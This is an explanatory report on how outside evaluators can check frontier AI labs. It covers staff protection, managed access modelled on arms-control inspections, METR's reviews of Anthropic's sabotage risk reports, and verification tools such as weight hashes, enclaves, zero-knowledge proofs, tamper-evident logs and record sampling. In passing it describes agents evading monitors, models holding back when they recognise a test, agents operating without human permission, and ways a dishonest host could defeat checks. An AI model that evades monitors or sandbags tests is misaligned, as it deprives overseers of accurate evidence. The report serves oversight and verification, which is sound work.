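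There is little direct evidence that this happened at OpenAI. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to the three researchers or to third parties. OpenAI disputed his characterisation, according to CNBC. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, although frightened employees would be unlikely to come forward to confirm it. Before the dismissals, staff criticised the company in public with some confidence. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

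Fear could make interviews much weaker evidence, and the evaluator may not be able to tell from the interviews themselves. In the earlier example, five engineers each had a 40 per cent chance of mentioning a fault. If fear cuts that to 10 per cent, the chance that all five stay silent rises from 8 to 59 per cent. An evaluator who doesn't know about the fear will treat their silence as much stronger evidence that there is no fault than it is. She could anonymously survey staff on whether they feel free to speak to her, and should lower her confidence if many say they don't.

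### Permission, a private channel and protection

A lab can reduce the fear by giving employees written permission to speak. The permission should name the evaluator, the subjects employees may discuss, the kinds of documents they may share, and someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases. It should also say that the lab won't punish honest mistakes. Employees should keep a copy outside the company's systems, because they may lose access the same day they lose their job. Korbak said that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Written permission also helps the lab, because it makes it easier to show that someone knowingly went beyond it.

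Permission to discuss a fixed list of subjects doesn't help staff whose concern isn't on it. They need a confidential channel to the evaluator that the lab can't read. Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's equipment, so a message to them there may not be private. The evaluator could instead run a reporting form on her own systems that accepts only descriptions of safety problems, not code, model weights or customers' data. An access agreement like Apollo's would need an exception to its notice rule. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to report each contact to the lab before following it up.

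An evaluator wouldn't have to publish what a source told her. If someone told her that a monitor had failed on a certain night, she could request the logs for the whole month and find the failure herself. This would protect the source better than requesting only that night's logs, and under terms like Apollo's it would also remove the need for an attestation.

Protection from retaliation has to cover more than dismissal, because a lab can also punish people by moving them off a project or denying them a promotion. Whistleblower laws may not help, since they mainly protect reports to authorities or managers, and an evaluator may be neither. The lab can partly fill this gap by contractually promising not to punish anyone for speaking to an evaluator in good faith. The promise need not cover an employee who hands over model weights or sells a secret.

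To make the promise credible, the lab could agree to have someone outside management review any punishment connected with an evaluation before the punishment takes effect. If there is an urgent security risk, the lab can suspend the employee's access during the review. The lab should give the employee its reasons in writing and a chance to answer them. The reviewer could then tell other staff which rule the employee broke, without revealing any secrets, and confirm that they may still speak to the evaluator.

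## Withholding confidential material openly

A lab that lets its staff speak freely will still want to withhold some material from the evaluator, and more from readers of her report. Trade secrets, personal data, security weaknesses and dangerous technical knowledge each need different handling.

Trade secrets, such as training methods, are valuable to competitors, but an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can usually see them if she keeps them out of her report. She can often do without personal data about customers and employees, who never agreed to take part in an evaluation, since a conversation in which a model lies is just as informative without the user's name. A security weakness is dangerous mainly until the lab repairs it, so the lab can withhold the details for a fixed time. Some technical knowledge, such as a model's correct answers about making a virus more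 transmissible, remains dangerous. A lab may want to withhold those answers even from most evaluators and have one vetted biologist read them and report how good they are.

An evaluator who is told only that material is "confidential" therefore doesn't know whether to ask for a name to be redacted, wait for a repair, or bring in a biologist.

### Managed access in arms control

Arms inspectors face a harder version of this problem, because the building next to a suspected weapons plant may contain military secrets. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, governs inspections that one member state demands of another it suspects of breaking the treaty. The host must let inspectors into the requested area within 108 hours of their arrival at the point of entry. The host and the inspectors then negotiate how much the inspectors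 will see inside.

The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products, so that the inspectors don't learn what else a factory makes. It may ask the inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

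In return, the host must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches, and may not use these protections to hide a breach of the treaty. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to provide another way to settle the concern that led to the inspection. It must also try to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to that concern, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

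The inspectors accept limits too. They should begin with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, and they may not seek or record clearly irrelevant information. The host can tell them at the opening briefing what it considers sensitive and unrelated to their purpose, so they know where the shielded areas are.

The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to a country's nuclear activities, also provides for managed access. According to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the IAEA must arrange managed access when a state asks and must protect the state's confidential information. Article 7 of the model protocol allows managed access to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or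 to protect commercial secrets. But the arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that a location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Hosts also have little time to prepare, since IAEA guidance (2014) covers some visits on 24 hours' notice and others on two hours or less.

The comparison with AI labs has limits. States accept these duties by treaty, whereas most labs accept evaluators by contract and can refuse terms they dislike. The chemical weapons rules on challenge inspections have also had little use, since no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Inspectors can often test a sample to answer a question such as whether a nerve agent is present, but an evaluator assessing how likely a model is to deceive its users may not know in advance which records matter. This makes it harder for her to agree that a shielded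 record is irrelevant.

### A rule for labs

A lab could adopt the same bargain and withhold any item for a stated reason, as long as it gives the evaluator another way to answer her question. If neither side can find one, the evaluator should report that the question remains open, and the lab should not present its claim as confirmed. The lab should also withhold no more than the reason requires. For example, protecting a customer's name doesn't justify withholding the whole conversation.

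Suppose a lab claims to have removed every document about making viruses more dangerous from a model's training data. It won't let the evaluator browse the data, because its choice of sources is a trade secret and the documents contain personal information. The two sides agree that she may search the data but see only the number of matches, much as chemical weapons inspectors may learn only whether a listed chemical is present.

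The auditor prepares 200 distinctive passages from published papers that the lab's filter should have caught. Before she reveals them, the lab gives her a hash of the searchable index, so she would notice if anyone then deleted the matching documents. She also adds 20 passages from popular web pages that almost any lab's data would include. If the search finds none of these 20, it is either broken or running on the wrong data.

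Suppose the search finds 19 of the 20 ordinary passages and 3 of the 200 dangerous ones. The first result shows that the search works, and the second shows that the filter missed something. The auditor can then ask to read the three documents, with names masked and a lab employee present, to see whether they describe a dangerous method in full or only quote a sentence about it.

A search for exact passages misses translations and paraphrases. To find those, an auditor could draw and read a random sample of the documents that the filter only just let through. If 1 per cent of those are dangerous, reading 300 gives her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If she sampled the whole dataset instead, and one document in 100,000 were dangerous, reading 300 would give her only a 0.3 per cent chance.

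The auditor can now report how many passages she found, how many borderline documents she read, and that she could not browse freely. The lab has kept its list of sources secret but can no longer claim that it removed every dangerous document. She still can't be certain that the lab trained this model on the data in the index. Verifying that would take cryptographic and other technical checks.

### Access, publication and conclusions

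Control over an evaluation can mean control over what the evaluator sees, what she publishes or what she concludes. Suppose a lab has records of ten incidents in which agents evaded a monitor. If it shows her only six, she may underestimate the problem, although she can allow for the gap if she knows about it. If it shows her all ten but forbids her to describe four, she has the full evidence, but her readers have to trust her. If it makes her change "the monitor is unreliable" to "the monitor could be improved", it is presenting its own opinion as hers.

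Confidentiality can justify limiting what an external auditor sees and publishes, but hardly ever justifies changing her conclusion. This is difficult only when the conclusion itself reveals a secret, such as "anyone can disable the monitor with this command". The lab can then ask her to leave out the command, but not to make the fault sound less serious.

A lab that controls what an evaluator publishes can end up controlling what she concludes. If it can veto her report, it can press for gentler wording without editing the text itself. An evaluator who isn't allowed to publish her best evidence may weaken a conclusion because she can't defend it in public. She may also soften her tone in response to the lab's comments, and a note about redactions would not show this change.

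### METR's reviews and its Frontier Risk Report

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the redacted version it planned to publish, and invited METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

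METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in confidence. Anthropic initially indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but it had managed only one interview by the end of its review.

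METR again saw the full risk report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version and marked each with a footnote, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it said that one passage labeled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It added that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

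Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and the answers led METR to drop or downgrade several criticisms. METR's report left out some of the answers, so readers could not always see why METR was satisfied.

Another of Anthropic's reports contained no redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on evidence the public could not see. Its argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR received the survey questions for its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, and learned that one employee had never directly answered the question about the threshold. METR called Anthropic's statement inaccurate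 and expected a correction. It also pointed out that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", which covers everything from almost impossible to nearly even odds.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this. It agreed only because of other evidence, such as its own tests and the model's record in public use. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but let METR publish it without redactions.

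The *Frontier Risk Report*, also published in May 2026, was METR's own assessment rather than a review of a lab's document. METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation highly robust.

| | Pilot review, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Automated R&D review, May 2026 | *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 |
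|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential material METR saw | Anthropic's full report, its internal review and sample test data | Anthropic's full report, a draft internal review and private answers | A confidential supplement and material from the March review | Raw chains of thought and internal information from each lab |
| Who approved disclosures | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Each lab, for its own information |
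| Who wrote the conclusions | METR | METR | METR | METR |
| Lab's power over publication | Review, which both sides informally understood as a check for secrets | Redaction and a general veto | Redaction and a general veto | No approval of the report, but a right to leave silently beforehand |
| Changes through the lab's review | None | METR reworded one minor criticism | None | Labs removed or anonymised some details |

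Anthropic's power to veto publication of the March and May reviews was serious, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. If Anthropic had used the veto, outsiders could have noticed that the review never appeared. METR wants future publication reviews to cover only redactions.

METR sent the labs a draft of the *Frontier Risk Report* a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to comments. But until a lab had approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public being told. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth lab took part and left when it disliked the findings.

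METR acknowledged other weaknesses. It mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details were removed without a note. It contested few redactions because it needed good relations with the labs. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the labs. No lab had to demand these choices, so a ban on vetoes would not prevent them.

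### The October 2026 talks over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. However, Reuters later reported that both companies had sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. Its sources were two unnamed people who knew about the talks. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

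To protect their secrets, the companies were discussing measures such as having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. These measures restrict how and where evaluators work, and a lab could adopt them without having any say over what evaluators write.

Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate and the two sides built a working relationship.

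Because a new evaluator may not recognise a trade secret, there is reason to check her draft for secrets, but not to approve the whole report. The exception for new evaluators could also be large. Accenture's Faculty would presumably count as new, and Anthropic's approval of its reports would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. METR, which had worked with Anthropic before, published reviews of two sections of the company's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, according to METR's *Updates* (2026).

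OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This would be an improvement on its earlier contracts. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes contract excerpts that required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One excerpt counted the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract as confidential, so the evaluator might not have been free to explain the contract's restrictions. Another ended most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, which is a sensible way to keep information from staying redacted after the reason for redacting it has passed.

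OpenAI's reply fits Apollo's November terms better than it fits the July review of OpenAI's monitoring. In that review, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

The contracts would be better evidence than the unnamed sources or the companies' replies. Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Such a clause may restrict a little or a lot, depending on how the contract defines "confidential". Labs could settle much of the argument by publishing their current clauses, as OpenAI did in 2025.

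Even under a generous contract, an evaluator still depends on the lab. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In their September open letter, which had more than 200 signatures by October, the researchers also ask for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

### When the secret is also the evidence

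The main objection to redaction is that it may remove the evidence of risk. A person familiar with past dealings with the labs told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

In METR's pilot review, part of Anthropic's case was that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. To support this, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which measures how much computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The figure helps an evaluator judge whether a model might have made an unexpected leap, but a competitor could also use it to see how quickly Anthropic is improving. METR agreed that Anthropic should redact the figure but considered it material to the assessment. At METR's suggestion,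 Anthropic added to the public report that it had shared such an estimate. Readers could therefore see that METR had taken the figure into account, though not what it was. METR could not directly verify it.

Giving a reason for withholding a passage helps because someone who has seen the passage can check the reason, as METR did with Anthropic's labels. It helps other readers much less, because the lab chooses the reason itself and "intellectual property" could describe almost anything a lab does.

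A note on how a redaction affects the conclusion is more useful. In a March review, METR wrote that the redacted information had no large influence on its conclusions and indicated where confidential material had informed its opinions, so readers could largely judge the argument from the public evidence. In its later study of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, METR gave notice that redactions covered important findings, and readers had to rely much more on METR's judgement. Labs may dislike publishing such a note, so the contract should let the evaluator write it without the lab's approval.

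A reason or a note is worth little unless someone independent has read the full text. Otherwise, a lab could label an embarrassing test result a trade secret and describe it as unimportant, and nobody outside would know. If a named organisation has read the text, the public can rely on that organisation, which has a reputation to lose. But METR admits that its need for good relations affected which redactions it contested, and a single reader can also be wrong. When a redaction is material, the lab could let a second evaluator, perhaps from a government institute, read the full text and publish a sentence on whether she agrees with the conclusion, which would reveal the secret to very few more people. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted report, but this is a weaker safeguard because the committee belongs to the organisation under examination.

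If a redaction is material and nobody independent has read the passage, the objection is right, and readers should give the claim no more weight than any other unsupported statement by the company. The same problem arises when a lab leaves evidence out of its report, except that readers can't see that anything is missing. METR noted in its March and May reviews that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the confidential information Anthropic had shared separately. An evaluator can partly address this problem by asking the lab for a list of the evidence it considered and left out, with a reason for each item, and publishing as much of the list as she can.

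## Checking what the lab shows: verification in hosted evaluation

An evaluator who works inside a lab uses the lab's copy of the model, the lab's computers and the lab's list of records. She can ask for a company attestation that all of these are genuine, but that only gives her another statement from the lab. To check for herself, she has to answer three questions:

- Is this the right model?
- Did the test run as reported?
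- Are the records complete?

Each part of what a lab shows evaluators needs its own check. A lab could supply exactly the model it sells but edit the model's answers, or it could run the test honestly but leave its worst incidents off the list it provides.

### Fingerprinting the model

A lab can identify a model by computing a cryptographic hash of the file that holds its weights. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The lab publishes the hash, or gives it to the evaluator, before testing begins. The evaluator then computes the hash of the file on the test machine and compares the two.

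Hashing a model's weights takes little compute, even for the largest models. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, which a server can hash in minutes. Anyone can repeat the calculation if the weights are public, but if they are secret, outsiders have to rely on someone who has computed the hash from the weights.

A matching hash shows that the right file is on the machine, but not that this file produced the answers. Whoever controls the machine could show the evaluator one file and send her prompts to a model running elsewhere. The weights are also only part of what customers use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes a fingerprint that also covers the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each word. An evaluator testing safeguards would want it to cover the filters and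 monitors too.

Labs often compress a model to save computing power, and the compressed copy has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically. So when two hashes differ, the evaluator knows that something has changed, but she has to find out what and whether it matters.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation around such enclaves for a lab and an evaluator who do not trust each other. It works as follows:

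1. The enclave starts up from publicly available software. The chip computes a hash of that software and signs it with a secret key that cannot leave the chip. This signed report is the hardware attestation.
2. The lab and the evaluator check the signature and confirm that the hash belongs to software they have both approved.
3. The lab sends in its encrypted model and the evaluator her encrypted tests. Only the enclave can decrypt them, so neither side sees the other's secrets.
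4. The enclave runs the tests and produces a score, together with a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test software and the questions.
5. The signed statement goes into a public log. Later, a customer whose prompts also run in an enclave can check that the same model is answering them.

The signature ties the answers to the model that produced them, which the fingerprint alone does not do. The enclave can also compress a model and sign a statement that links the hashes of the original and compressed versions.

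Schnabl and colleagues built a working version on Amazon's cloud and ran three standard tests, with 500 prompts from each. The enclave ran on ordinary processors and had little memory, so they used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits. It answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for an uncompressed copy on a graphics processor (GPU). The enclave produced about two tokens a second, and the GPU produced 202. At the prices they list, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU. Their better-known figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave.

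Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in enclaves to bring the extra cost down to about five times. When they wrote, however, these enclaves could not span several GPUs, which the largest models require. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, had used enclaves for evaluation in 2023, though Schnabl and colleagues say its system lacked generality and reproducibility. Labs have their own reason to improve the technology, which Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents as a way to protect model weights and users' data.

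An enclave replaces trust in the lab with trust in the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have broken enclaves several times, for example through memory aliasing, which makes two addresses refer to the same piece of memory. Someone with physical access to the memory modules can set this up, and in a hosted evaluation the lab has that access because it owns the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. Faking the result would then require breaking every enclave, although breaking any one of them would be enough to steal the model.

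Their design also releases only a score. This protects the lab's secrets, but the evaluator could not read the answers and notice, for instance, that the model kept remarking on being tested. An evaluator who needs transcripts would have to negotiate for them before the enclave starts. Secure enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time, as Charnock and colleagues note.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

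A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. A lab could use one to show that a model with a particular fingerprint gave a particular answer, while keeping the weights secret. The guarantee is mathematical, so it holds no matter who owns the computer running the model.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole evaluations. A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The lab publishes the hash of its weights, runs the test, and produces a proof for each answer. It can publish these proofs together or combine them into a single proof of the final score. A customer who later doubts which model answered her can challenge the lab to prove that the answer came from the weights with that hash. The lab can produce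 this proof after answering, so customers need not wait for it. If the challenges are random, the lab cannot know which answers it will have to prove.

Their language model was small and modelled on GPT-2. Proofs for large models remained slow. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which does the same in seconds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its speed as about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre GPU.

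Two other systems appeared the same month. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one that proves longer replies but does not hide the weights. The other, by Song, checks only a random part of the model's calculation.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model with a complete published proof | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion | 4 billion, in a development setting |
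| What a proof covers | One token by default; optionally the whole reply, by a looser standard | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops | A random sample of the calculation |
| Hides the weights | Yes, but not the model's architecture | No; about 19,000 proofs would reveal them | Meant to, but the argument for the measured version is incomplete |
| Time to produce | 72–94 times the GPU time of ordinary processing | 41–50 times as long as computing the same tokens | 450 seconds of GPU time for one reply from a 0.6-billion-parameter model |
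| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 110–500 MB | About 8 MB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19–56 seconds on one processor core | About 10 milliseconds for one part of the proof |

FlashProve is practical for a test made up of short questions. Suppose an evaluator asks 10,000 questions and each exchange fills the system's limit of 1,024 tokens. One H100 would need about 26 hours to prove them all, and the evaluator's computer would need about two days to check the proofs. The lab would first need 39 minutes to create a commitment to the weights, which would cover roughly 16 million requests. But the token limit rules out most tests of AI agents. A single attempt at one of AISI's cyber ranges can use 100 million tokens.

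A more awkward problem is that models normally calculate with rounded decimal numbers, so the result can vary slightly with the hardware and with how many requests it handles at once. FlashProve and Sable instead prove the output of a version that uses only whole numbers, which gives the same result every time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A lab therefore could not prove those replies under the strict standard, although the mismatches don't suggest that anyone swapped the model.

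To use such a proof in an evaluation, the lab would have to test the whole-number version, and the result would apply to what customers use only if the lab served them that version too. When Solberg measured the loss of quality for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the whole-number version produced the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time and scored 1.4 percentage points lower on a broad knowledge test.

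According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter reply. A lab could therefore remove the dangerous end of an answer and still obtain a valid proof of the rest. Proofs of this kind also can't show that the test was a good one. If a model recognised the test and held back, the proof would still be valid even though the answers were misleading.

Anthropic's researchers used Lean, a program for checking mathematical arguments, to verify the protocol's security. The verification doesn't cover the program that produces the proofs or the fast program that checks them. Anthropic describes the release as a research prototype.

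### Spot checks and repeat runs

Checking only part of the calculation takes far less computation than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the lab first commits to a record of everything the model calculated, and the checker then picks random parts for the lab to open. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system needed 388 seconds for a full proof. But the opened parts reveal some of the model's weights.

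Spot checks are better at catching a lab that cheats throughout than one that cheats rarely. At its default settings, Song's system would accept a lab that substituted just under half the tokens in every reply. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would raise the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the cost by about 6.6. Song chose the default to catch companies that save money by running a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. A lab may need to change only a few answers to pass a safety test, so the default is much too lax for safety tests.

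An evaluator inside the lab can more simply rerun some of the prompts on a machine she trusts. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses a model's internal activity into a short code that the evaluator can compare with her own run. This comparison can reveal a change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues compare the tokens in a reply with those a trusted copy of the model would have produced, allowing for harmless numerical differences.

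Song objects that such methods require the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which customers of a closed model never have. An embedded evaluator could use all three without taking them off the premises. That access would also avoid the difficulty in the experiments on substituted responses, where the auditor had to judge from the outside whether a response was genuine. The check takes roughly one extra run per answer and works with the model the lab really uses. It can fail if the lab also controls the second machine, because the lab could then run the same wrong model twice.

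### Tamper-evident logs

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Editing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so the lab would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the edit. If the evaluator receives the latest hash every hour, she can detect changes to any entry more than an hour old.

These logs cost little. Web browsers already rely on public ones to check websites' security certificates, so they work on a very large scale.

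The log preserves whatever someone first wrote in it, including false entries, and it contains nothing about events that nobody logged. It also doesn't protect records made before it began, so if a lab starts one on the first day of the evaluator's visit, the records from the year she came to examine are unprotected.

### Neutral hosts, private tests and the live service

A neutral host is an organisation, independent of both the lab and the evaluator, that runs the test on its own computers. This prevents the lab from redirecting prompts or editing answers. It is also a form of managed access, because the evaluator gets results without ever holding the weights. The host still doesn't know whether the lab sent it the right model, so it has to check the model's fingerprint too.

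The main drawback of a neutral host is that it adds another place from which someone could steal the weights. Large cloud companies already run the biggest models for customers, but several of them have invested in the labs and are hardly neutral. A government institute would have less of a commercial conflict, though it might lack the computers. No evaluation of a leading closed model on a fully neutral host appears to be public. A simpler compromise is to keep the server at the lab in a room with two locks, so that neither the lab nor the evaluator can open it alone. The evaluator installs the software, and the lab copies the weights onto the server.

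An evaluator can also keep her questions secret until the test begins, which prevents the lab from training the model on them or preparing answers. This is already common with large models, and the main burden is writing new questions. Before the test, she can give the lab a hash of her questions so that she can't later drop the ones that made the model look good. Once the questions are on the lab's computers, the lab can read them unless the test runs in an enclave, so she should assume that she can't reuse them.

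After release, the evaluator can ask the public service the same kinds of questions through an ordinary customer account. Suppose the tested model refused 90 per cent of 200 harmful requests and the public one refuses 80 per cent of 200 similar ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 comparisons. To be equally sure about a gap of two percentage points, she would need about 3,800 requests to each model. The comparison costs little more than the requests and works with the largest models, but a lab that recognises her account could give it special treatment. If only employees use the model, she would have to ask an engineer to run the questions on the copy the team normally uses.

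### How many records to sample

These methods mostly concern the model and its test. An evaluator may also have to judge thousands of incident reports, transcripts and decisions, more than she has time to read. She can instead read a random sample and calculate how likely that sample is to expose alterations.

Let *f* be the share of the records that the lab has altered, *r* the probability that she recognises an altered record when she reads it, and *n* the number she reads. A record drawn at random exposes the lab only if it is altered and she recognises this, which has probability *f* × *r*. It fails to expose the lab with probability 1 − *fr*. The probability that all *n* records fail is (1 − *fr*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so her chance of catching at least one alteration is:

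P = 1 − (1 − *fr*)ⁿ

Suppose the lab lists 10,000 records and has altered 1 per cent of them. If an evaluator reads 300 records at random and recognises every alteration she sees, her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If she recognises only half, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent, and she would have to read about 600 records to bring it back to 95 per cent.

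The formula treats each draw as independent, as if she might pick the same record twice. This hardly matters for a sample this small, and the exact figure in the first case is 95.3 per cent. The length of the list doesn't matter much either. A sample of 300 from a million records would work about as well if 1 per cent of them were altered.

A more important assumption is that her chance of recognising each alteration is independent of the others. If the lab made every alteration in the same way, she may recognise all of them or none. If she has a 50 per cent chance of being able to recognise that kind of alteration, her chance of catching the lab is about 48 per cent, and reading more records can never raise it above 50 per cent.

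The auditor must also draw the sample herself, after the lab has fixed the records and given her a hash of them. If a program instead chose the sample based on the contents of the list of records, and the lab could run it first, the lab could keep making trivial changes to the list and rerunning the program until the sample missed every altered record. With a 5 per cent chance of success each time, this would take about 20 attempts on average.

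Random sampling is a poor way to find one crucial record. If the lab has rewritten a single incident report out of 10,000, a sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including it. The evaluator should read all the reports on the most serious incidents and sample the rest.

### Records that are not on the list

If the lab leaves a record off the list, the evaluator can't find it by checking the list, whether she reads 300 records or all 10,000. Checking every record could even mislead her, because all the records on the list might be genuine.

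To find missing records, she needs evidence that someone else produced or that exists for another purpose. The agents' message board was such a source in the Hugging Face investigation. The same formula applies when she compares an independent source with the records. If 5 per cent of the source's entries have no matching record, checking 60 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap.

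Records of computing use are especially helpful because every model run takes processor time. Suppose a lab's billing system shows that a group of machines used 52,000 GPU-hours in a month, while the listed runs add up to 46,800. The lab explains that 4,500 of the missing 5,200 hours went to failed jobs and maintenance, and shows the evaluator the tickets. That leaves 700 unexplained hours, and she can ask for more records about them. The billing records don't show what happened in those hours, and the explanation may be innocent, but she now knows that the list of runs may be incomplete.

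Any such account has a margin of error. If the billing system is accurate to within 1 per cent, a run of 500 GPU-hours could go undetected. The figures should also come from people who had no part in preparing the list, such as the finance department, an outside cloud company or the electricity supplier. The figures cover only declared machines.

States trying to verify an international agreement on AI would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a government could leave an entire data centre off its declaration. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI development without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure, lists repeat computation and analog sensors among the subjects discussed. Sensors could measure a building's power use without reading its data. An agreement might also limit how developers train their models, but proofs about training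 are less developed than proofs about answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured its method only on models of up to 13 billion parameters.

### A combined arrangement

Suppose a lab invites an evaluator for three weeks to check two claims: that its new model reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks, and that the lab has a complete record of incidents from the past year. The two sides could combine the methods as follows:

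1. A month before the visit, the lab deposits hashes of the model, its safeguards and the list of incident records with a third party. The evaluator deposits a hash of her questions.
2. The lab puts the model on a server behind two locks, with no connection to other computers. If the model fits in an enclave, the server uses one. The evaluator checks the hashes before she decrypts her questions.
3. The server writes every prompt and answer to a tamper-evident log, and she sends its latest hash to the third party each hour.
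4. She repeats 200 randomly chosen prompts on a second server that a neutral host has set up.
5. She reads all the serious incident records and a random 300 of the others. She then picks 60 alerts from the security team's own system, looks for the matching records, and compares the lab's list of model runs with its computing bills.
6. A month after release, she questions the public service through an account that doesn't carry her name.

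This arrangement doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof. For now, such proofs cover only short exchanges with a special version of the model, so one would add little. Most of the arrangement's cost is staff time and a second server.

A dishonest host could try to defeat it in several ways:

| What the host does | What should expose it | How the host could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the model just before the test | The hash differs from the deposited one | It deposits the hash of a specially cautious model from the start |
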